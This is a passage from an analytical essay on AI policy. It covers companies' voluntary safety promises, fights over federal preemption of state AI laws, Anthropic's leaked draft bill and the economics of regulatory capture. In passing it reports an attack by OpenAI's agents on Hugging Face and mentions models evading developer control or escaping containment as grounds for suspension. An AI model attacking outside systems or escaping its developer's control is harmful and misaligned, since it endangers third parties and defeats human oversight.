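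Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic waste when membership of conservation groups rose, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This fits their model, but conservation groups also organise boycotts and lawsuits, which companies may have feared more than new laws. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper whose model includes boycotts, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for most industries because the AI models a law covers can change within months.

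*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less keen on much stricter regulation, especially when every company in an industry joined. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) compared the tactic to the e-cigarette company JUUL restricting sales of sweet and fruity flavours to head off a ban on all flavours. The experiments measured opinions, though, and whether a law passes also depends on many other things.

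### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt. One part committed them to keep cutting pollution. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, but until 2002 the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for members who fell short.

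Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the code cut pollution. They followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that factories must report to the government. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted more than others of their size and type. Members cut pollution no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they cut it more slowly.

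Companies that join the code may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might push the company to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several estimates, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for plant size, was 7–9% higher. They had to use employee numbers as a rough measure of output, and emissions data don't capture other matters the code covered, such as emergency planning.

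These studies show that the programme failed to cut pollution, but they don't show that it prevented a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that policymakers described it as a model for other industries. They also cite Michael Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

The American nuclear industry's equivalent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation. Joseph Rees, who studied it, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and a federal regulator could punish those who ignored it. There are also few frontier AI companies, but most of their shared promises have had no such regulator behind them.

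### Safety tests as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques can influence the law, much as lobbying does. They call this "regulatory backburning", after the practice of fighting a wildfire by burning the fuel in its path, because voluntary safety measures reduce the demand for regulation before lawmakers can act on it.

Their main example is evaluations, the tests that safety frameworks rely on. Companies describe these tests as rigorous, which supports the promise to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerously capable, but they also describe the science of testing as too young to write into law. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that public effort should go into improving them. In 2024, Dario Amodei wrote of SB 1047, a California safety bill, that the immaturity of the science "is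 a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Both descriptions lead to the same policy of funding more research and keeping the rules voluntary. Anthropic had also assured customers that its safety framework would not change how they used Claude.

Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in other cases. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was vital to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it. Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. A European Parliament document said that the method "ensures" the AI follows the rules, a claim that could make human oversight look unnecessary.

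They don't claim that these techniques are ineffective. An evaluation can protect people and also weaken the case for a law, and a company may run it for either reason or both, so their argument is fair but hard to test. They don't show that any lawmaker voted differently because of a company's evaluations. The open-source exemption comes closest to showing this, but many independent developers wanted it too.

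The two descriptions of testing are also less contradictory than they sound. A test may be good enough to show that a model can help with a cyberattack but too crude to show that it can't. A company could then reasonably use the test to trigger its own safeguards and object to a law that requires it. But immature tests are not a good reason to oppose laws that make companies publish their results, report accidents or give outside testers access.

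### Three rounds of promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made safety commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, with outside experts involved, to share information about risks and to protect their models from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so on paper they were a stopgap, not a replacement for law. Researchers later found that the companies had kept them unevenly.

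Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

The third round was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

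Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict such a promise then, since alarm about AI had risen sharply over the summer and elections were five weeks away. The Accord included most of the leading American developers, though Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect on opinion when every company in an industry joined. But in the model, companies restrain themselves to satisfy people who want a law, and Trump had dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces". In February, his staff had told Utah's Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The Accord may therefore have suited the White House,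 which didn't want a law, as much as it suited the companies.

### The contest over state laws

A company that satisfies Congress still has to deal with the states, several of which have passed their own AI laws. Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, would remove that problem. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

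In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. Google told the White House that year that a national framework should replace the patchwork of state laws. By September 2026, OpenAI's public position had changed, and Reuters reported that it was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

Google and Meta also belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that lobbies for a single national standard. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law this year, but he signed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association's economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption,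 which the economist assumed rather than measured.

Meta has spent the most openly on elections. It put $65 million into the 2026 midterms and got $25 million back, according to the reporter Teddy Schleifer, whom thezvi quotes. thezvi takes the refund as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground, though Meta may have decided that the money wasn't needed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a national standard and campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. Google relies more on conventional lobbying. Its parent company reported spending about $15 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Meta reported more than $24 million, but these totals cover every subject, including taxes and privacy.

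This spending doesn't prove that a company opposes safety rules, because a business can sincerely want one strict national law instead of fifty different state laws. The strength of the national law it would accept in exchange is better evidence, and in 2026 two detailed proposals allowed a comparison.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill's main duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and larger developers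 would have to do more, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Anthropic published its own ideas in June, in what it called an Advanced AI Framework, and then turned them into a draft bill that it showed to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The two proposals compare as follows:

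| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | In the June framework, developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Power to write further rules | Strong | Almost none |
| Power to halt a model | Broader emergency power | Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge |
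| Outside evaluators | Independent audits | Registered with the government, paid by the developer, employed continuously |
| State laws | No "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Overrides state rules in the same three areas and limits states' power to halt models |

#### How the halt would work

Under Anthropic's draft, developers would hire evaluators to periodically examine them and their models, and could not tie the payment to the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, suspension would require a foreseeable and imminent danger that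 the model will cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

A cyberattack on hospitals that threatened to kill 20 people, seriously injure 20 more and do $900 million of damage would not meet the test. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July did far less harm. To suspend those models, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that something much worse was about to happen. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, so it was over in about the time an evaluator would be allowed for filing a warning.

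In the simple model, the draft would raise p, because outsiders would examine every large developer and developers would have to report serious incidents. It would raise L less, since the government could use its strongest penalty only when catastrophe was close.

#### The critics

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said parts of the bill had made him "viscerally angry". His main complaint, quoted by thezvi, was that it could leave the public less protected than existing law does. State courts already have general powers to stop a defendant from causing harm, but the draft appeared to prevent states from using them to suspend a model. The federal power that replaced them would be hard to use because the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not be instructed to defer to its findings. The judge would also have to weigh the harm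 of a suspension to the developer, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

Other critics compared the draft with Anthropic's earlier statements. In June, the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Pre-empting state laws contradicts that statement only if the draft is weak. Bores argued that the draft was weak because it fell short of the June framework and, in places, of existing state laws. By Anthropic's own standard, he said, it should not have overridden any state law.

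Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that lawmakers were unusually ready to act and that passing a weak law now could prevent a stronger one later. thezvi objected to the timing for a similar reason, inferring that Anthropic was trying to get the bill through in the last weeks of a Republican Congress. Anthropic says only that congressional offices had asked what its ideas would look like as a bill.

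#### Bullock's partial defence

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than any other frontier company had offered. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information, but was weaker in some key ways. He thought new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act because political momentum had shifted towards safety since July. He also criticised the lack of government licensing for auditors, who would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. TRUSTe, which certified websites that paid it, is an example of how such competition can go wrong. Banning payments tied to the result doesn't remove the danger, because a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

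Bullock also gave the best argument for the draft's weak enforcement. A president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers and broad rule-making, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon excluded it from contracts in 2026, and in June Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The journalist Kelsey Piper read the draft the same way but less kindly, concluding that fear of a sudden order from the executive branch had shaped the company's policy more than anything else.

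That fear would explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved, but not why the judge should have to weigh the developer's losses, or why state courts should lose their powers. thezvi proposes roughly that the government be able to halt a model at once and give the developer a quick hearing afterwards. Developers would then bear the losses from a mistaken halt, whereas Anthropic's version leaves the public exposed to the model's risks while the court decides.

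#### Anthropic's reply and what followed

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He wrote that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that pre-emption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He said Anthropic would change the wording to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. The thresholds came from California law, he said, and it was probably time to reconsider them. He added that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and would require reports when a model escaped containment and entered outside systems. thezvi called the power over internal use a big improvement but still thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

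By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company quickly conceded on the wording that had drawn the most anger. It was more guarded about the court's role, and Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof while accepting that it must not be so high that nobody could use the power.

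The politics then moved against pre-emption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan announced that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws as "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override weaker ones. By the end of the month, she had published only a summary.

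*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, the trade group's head, argued that conflicting state rules weigh most on smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, objected to a temporary freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal floor would address Fiefia's objection better than Schruers's, because companies could still face fifty different sets of rules above it.

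### Whether voluntary practice teaches lawmakers

Supporters of voluntary measures argue that such measures show lawmakers what to require. In 2022 nobody knew what a safety framework for a frontier model should contain. Companies wrote several, outsiders criticised them, and lawmakers could then require something that already existed. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act includes model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks and independent evaluation, all of which some companies adopted before any American law required them. Anthropic says its coming proposals on evaluators will draw on its own experience with them.

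This history counts against a simple version of the argument that voluntary measures head off binding law. If voluntary frameworks had satisfied the public, California and New York would not have passed laws that require them. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but it has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so its inaction is weak evidence about the effect of company promises.

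The two accounts are compatible, because voluntary practice can influence what a law contains while also delaying or weakening it. Lawmakers find it easiest to copy what companies already do, and companies tend to adopt the less demanding measures first. California law now requires companies to publish a framework. The Seoul promise not to release a model above a risk threshold is more demanding, and Anthropic's draft would turn it into a power that the government could use only in an emergency and with a judge's permission.

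The gap of more than two years between the White House commitments and California's law is hard to judge, because some of that time went into learning what to require and some into campaigns against earlier bills such as SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. A company that wants to teach lawmakers has no reason to oppose a law that requires what it already does, while a company that wants to forestall regulation will keep calling the practice too new to regulate. By that standard, Anthropic's draft counts partly in its favour, since it would make testing and outside evaluation compulsory for Anthropic and its rivals. OpenAI's offer of March 2025 counts against OpenAI, because it would have kept cooperation voluntary while removing the state laws.

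## Supporting regulation that costs rivals more

A company may support a law because the law would hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of it, since leaders of both companies have asked for rules that would apply to the whole industry. A company can do this without lying, and the law may still be a good one.

### When a company gains from its own burden

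*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when this tactic is profitable in an industry with one dominant company, which sets the price, and many small ones, which produce as much as is profitable at that price. If the small companies' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant company can charge more without losing sales. The dominant company therefore gains from a rule that raises its own costs too, if the price it can charge at its current output rises by more than its average cost.

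Suppose a company sells 100 units at a price of 50 and a cost of 30 per unit, so it earns 2,000. A new rule raises its cost per unit to 32 and its rivals' costs by more, which lets it charge 56. If it still sells 100 units, it earns 2,400. Its customers pay 600 more, of which 200 covers the cost of compliance and 400 is extra profit.

The size of the price increase depends on customers as well as rivals. In the model, the price rises by the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) divided by 1 + e/((1 − m)s). Here m is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers' purchases fall by e% and the rivals' output rises by s%. If m is 0.6, e is 0.5, s is 2 and the rule adds 10 to the rivals' marginal cost, the price rises by about 6.2. If customers cut their purchases more sharply, so that e is 2, it rises by only about 2.9. If the dominant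 company's own average cost rose by 4, it would gain in the first case and lose in the second.

Unlike a price war, this tactic doesn't require the dominant company to lose money first, and it can be profitable even if no rival goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman's example is a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant company almost nothing. In a later working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Coate and Kleit compared the theory with two well-known cases and found that the facts of both contradicted it. They accepted the logic but called its practical uses "extremely limited".

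Most of the cost of complying with an AI safety law is fixed, because a safety framework takes about as much work to write for a thousand customers as for a billion. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't change what a rival spends to serve one more customer, so it may not affect prices. The dominant company gains mainly if the cost makes some rivals leave the market or stops new ones from entering.

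A fixed cost is also much heavier for a small company. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, an invented figure, and lawmakers then exempt companies with revenue below $500 million:

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

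The exemption removes the whole burden from the new company but leaves the $600 million company paying about 80 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant. It also makes a company's profit drop when it crosses the threshold. A company that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit earns $49.9 million just below the threshold, and after crossing it would need about $699 million in revenue to earn as much. That could discourage a slow-growing company from expanding. A company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026 would get through that revenue range in about two months.

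### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976. He expected businesses to oppose expensive rules, but some feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Yandle published in 1983, explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the public good.

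Yandle thought the pattern was very old, citing a clause that London's weavers got into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. Years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains why an odd coalition can succeed, but that doesn't make the resulting law bad, since a Sunday closing law may reduce drunkenness whoever lobbied for it.

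In AI regulation, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the companies that build the most advanced models are the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because an AI executive can believe in the danger and also profit from the law, whereas a bootlegger's only motive is profit. The comparison also applies to opponents of regulation, who include academic researchers and small developers who object to AI laws on principle, as well as large companies and investors who would lose money under them.

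### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some of the best evidence that a rule meant to protect the public can favour large companies. It limits how organisations handle personal data, and since 25 May 2018 regulators have been able to enforce it with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how websites responded. Most sites use outside vendors to place adverts, count visitors or host videos, and a visitor's browser contacts those vendors when it loads the page. The researchers chose more than 27,000 sites from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018 they visited the sites through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each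 site used. On their first visits, they found more than 375,000 links between sites and vendors.

| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Market concentration, all types | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

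Concentration measures how much a few large vendors dominate, and most of the increase came from Google and Facebook. Three-quarters of the overall fall in vendor use happened within two days of the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. The later recovery is harder to interpret because sites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, regulators issued few fines in 2018, and the researchers had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. They also didn't observe prices, so they can't show that the large vendors charged more.

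A second study, *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Most vendors lost market share, while Google gained considerably. Even sites with no European audience cut their links to vendors.

Concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' owners, rather than their visitors, chose the larger vendors. Johnson and colleagues think a site may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems less likely to break the law. A business buying an AI model could reason in the same way. An exemption for small developers would save them the cost of an audit, but a cautious customer might still choose a supplier that had been audited.

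### OpenAI's call for licences

The proposal that drew the most suspicion was OpenAI's call for the government to license AI. Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the government should license AI tools, as it licenses nuclear power plants. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this, and agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away.

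Before anyone objected that regulation would burden smaller companies, Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other leading companies, and that it should not slow startups or open-source projects. A few days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* recommended exempting anyone below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, agreed with him but warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules that bind it. Marcus said lawmakers might appear to act while only keeping smaller companies out.

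Altman's exemption would have protected small startups, but it would have done less for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. Elon Musk announced xAI two months after the hearing. Under a licensing law, xAI would have needed permission once it became a serious competitor, and its chances would have depended largely on the agency. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier brought benefits as well as dangers, since fewer developers are easier to watch. That is a reasonable view of safety, but it also suited OpenAI as the market leader.

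OpenAI did not pursue licensing for long. In May 2025 Altman told Congress that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier testimony. When OpenAI called for compulsory national rules in September 2026, it did not return to licences. Its proposals have roughly followed the mood in Washington, which was alarmed in 2023, hostile to regulation in 2025 and alarmed again in 2026. OpenAI's own explanation is that recent models are much more capable (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Either way, if OpenAI had a settled plan to use licensing as a barrier to rivals, it would probably have kept asking for it.

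### Who would pay under the state laws

State bills are a better test than speeches because they define who has to comply. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants the heaviest safety rules to cover only a "handful" of well-funded developers, and most of the recent bills are limited in that way.

| Bill | Who falls under it | Who would pay | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those developers | Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk backed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. |
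| California SB 53 (law since 2025) | Developers using more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Mostly the largest developers | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked for other ways to comply, and now counts itself as a supporter. |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect in 2027) | Much the same as SB 53, after amendments | Mostly the largest developers | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. |
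| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Those developers | OpenAI says it supported it. |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to recognise them as AI risk assessors | The assessors, and developers that hire them | OpenAI endorsed it in September 2026. |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | The auditors, and probably their clients | OpenAI endorsed it in September 2026. |

The first four bills exempt small startups, and the companies that supported them would have to pay, so they don't fit the simplest form of the charge, that the companies want to burden startups with paperwork. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though that bill was closer to Altman's 2023 request than any of the later ones. It said at the time that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models.

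Positions on SB 1047 also contradict the idea that the largest companies benefit most from a flat cost. Google opposed the bill, while Anthropic accepted it after lawmakers had softened it, partly at Anthropic's request. Yet a flat cost of $20 million would have been only 0.006% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company (about $350 billion), compared with about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of that year (about $1 billion).

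Regulation can still give a company an advantage over its rivals if the company already does what the law requires. If a law required safety work costing $20 million a year and Anthropic already spent $18 million on it, the law would add $2 million to Anthropic's annual costs and $20 million to those of a large rival that had done none of the work. Anthropic would gain on that rival even if the law hurt no startups. But the rival would be paying for safety work it had skipped, and careful companies in a race need such a law to avoid losing to careless ones. A sincere company and a calculating one would both support the bill, so it is better judged by its contents than by who supports it. A requirement that lowers risk is worth having even if it also helps Anthropic, whereas one that only generates documents would mainly give Anthropic a competitive advantage.

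Anthropic has also taken positions that reduced its influence. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the company lobbied Congress against overriding state AI laws, which angered White House officials when most technology companies were trying to please them. Albergotti thought this might later help Anthropic recruit researchers or deal with the next president. Accepting an immediate loss for a possible later gain is still better evidence of conviction than supporting a popular law.

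Large companies may gain more of an advantage from access to the people drafting rules than from the rules' thresholds. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026) cites a New York Times report that in May 2026 officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned federal review of new models. Alberto infers that officials probably left out the rest of the industry. The White House later made the review voluntary.

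### Sacks against Amodei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei replied that month that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The second point holds for startups that build apps on Claude, but not for those that train competing models, which are Anthropic's rivals.

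The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks had left the post but still co-chaired Trump's council of science advisers. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said that Amodei's warnings were fuelling a backlash against the industry. Amodei replied on 15 August that it was a "false choice" to say society must either spread AI widely without regulation or concentrate it in a few companies through regulation (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). He said people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. Sacks answered two days later that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

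Neither man proved much in this exchange, because regulation has done both. The useful disagreement was over a proposed body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks, quotes his attack on the plan that month. He claimed that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that every new model would wait in line for approval. The wait would lose a leading company sales, but it could put a startup with six months of cash out of business.

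After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks changed his criticism. In a post of 13 September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, calling them a duopoly that needed nobody's permission. He argued that the risk of lawsuits and customers' demands already gave them commercial reasons to be careful. He also objected to their wanting outside evaluators for competitors that weren't at the frontier, and wrote that making their restraint conditional on regulation would show it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

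That challenge is fair to a company that says its own unreleased models are too dangerous, but it is weaker as a test of motive. In the race models, a company that slows down alone can lose the prize to a rival that doesn't, so even a company that sincerely wanted caution would ask for a rule covering everyone. Amodei did commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which should count in its favour under Sacks's test. Sacks's criticism is stronger on slowing down, which Anthropic didn't commit to doing alone.

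Sacks prefers product liability, meaning lawsuits after a product causes harm. Townhall's column argues for liability on the grounds that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with the harm a product causes. It also notes that Amodei's essay called for audits and never mentioned liability. This is a good argument for ordinary harms, but after a catastrophe a court can't collect more than the company is worth, and the payment would come too late for the victims. Sacks also has a commercial interest, since venture capitalists make money from startups that would rather avoid regulation.

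### Developers that publish their models

Exemptions based on revenue don't help a large company whose way of doing business makes a rule harder to follow. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run or change it. However much they spend, they can't watch how people use the copies, block dangerous users or switch the copies off, as a company that keeps its model on its own computers can.

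Rules about shutdown or monitoring can therefore raise one kind of developer's costs far more than another's. Meta made this argument against SB 1047, and legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies of a model that the developer still controlled. Townhall's column names Meta as the competitor most exposed to new federal rules, because its open models put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, which can't buy or outspend Meta. Meta made over $60 billion in profit the previous year, so it could afford a compliance department, and its problem would be the type of rule.

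OpenAI says it doesn't want safety law to become "open-weights policy by another name". Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier, and OpenAI signed a letter in favour of American open-weight models. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier, at which point a fixed threshold would start to cover them. If lawmakers raise the threshold each year to keep up with the leading models, they'll exempt models that would have counted as dangerous the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, that regulating only the most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

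There is a safety reason to treat published models differently, since nobody can recall them and users can strip out their safeguards. A heavier burden on their developers may therefore reflect a greater risk. Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare counts only buyers' gains and companies' profits, so it would miss any reduction in harm to other people. To judge such a rule, lawmakers would need to estimate how much risk it removes, which they can't do from its effect on Meta's costs.

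### Who approves the auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 could also raise costs more for some developers than others. SB 813 would let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, while AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. OpenAI endorsed both bills after they had passed the legislature. The bills include little about which developers are large, so their effect on competition would depend on how many auditors win approval and what they charge.

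Suppose the state approves five organisations, each able to assess eight models a year. If five large developers each release six models a year, they use 30 of the 40 places, leaving 10 for everyone else. If the shortage raises the price of an assessment from $1 million to $3 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.006% of its revenue for each assessment, and one with $100 million pays 3%. Small companies might be legally free to skip the assessment, but the behaviour of websites in the GDPR study suggests that customers could start to expect it anyway.

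Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press, in a report published by the Los Angeles Times, that the leading companies weren't asking for more oversight from the centre and were vowing to set their own auditing terms and pick particular evaluators. Stosz also has a stake in who does the evaluating, because he now works for Transluce, an evaluation laboratory, and chairs a forum that is drafting best practices for the field. Established evaluators could raise their own rivals' costs if they write the standards that new ones must meet.

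Sacks objects that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's column cites Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, early Anthropic investors who have also funded AI safety work. Shared funders are a reason for disclosure, but they don't show that METR treats Anthropic leniently. Comparing METR's findings on Anthropic with its findings on competitors would be a better test.

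Governments could reduce the unequal burden by paying the assessors themselves and charging developers in proportion to revenue. A levy of 0.04% would take $20 million a year from the $50 billion company, $240,000 from the $600 million one and $40,000 from the $100 million one. This arrangement would also stop developers from choosing the most lenient assessor, but it would shorten the queue only if the government used the money to train or approve more assessors.

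## Grants, publications and careers in safety research

METR and Transluce are part of a wider field of nonprofit and university researchers who study how to make AI safer. These researchers don't sell models, but they need grants, publications and jobs, which are easier to get when other people regard their work as safety research. They can respond by taking on a problem that matters for safety or by describing existing work in safety terms, and funders can't always tell which they have done.

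### What the label can bring

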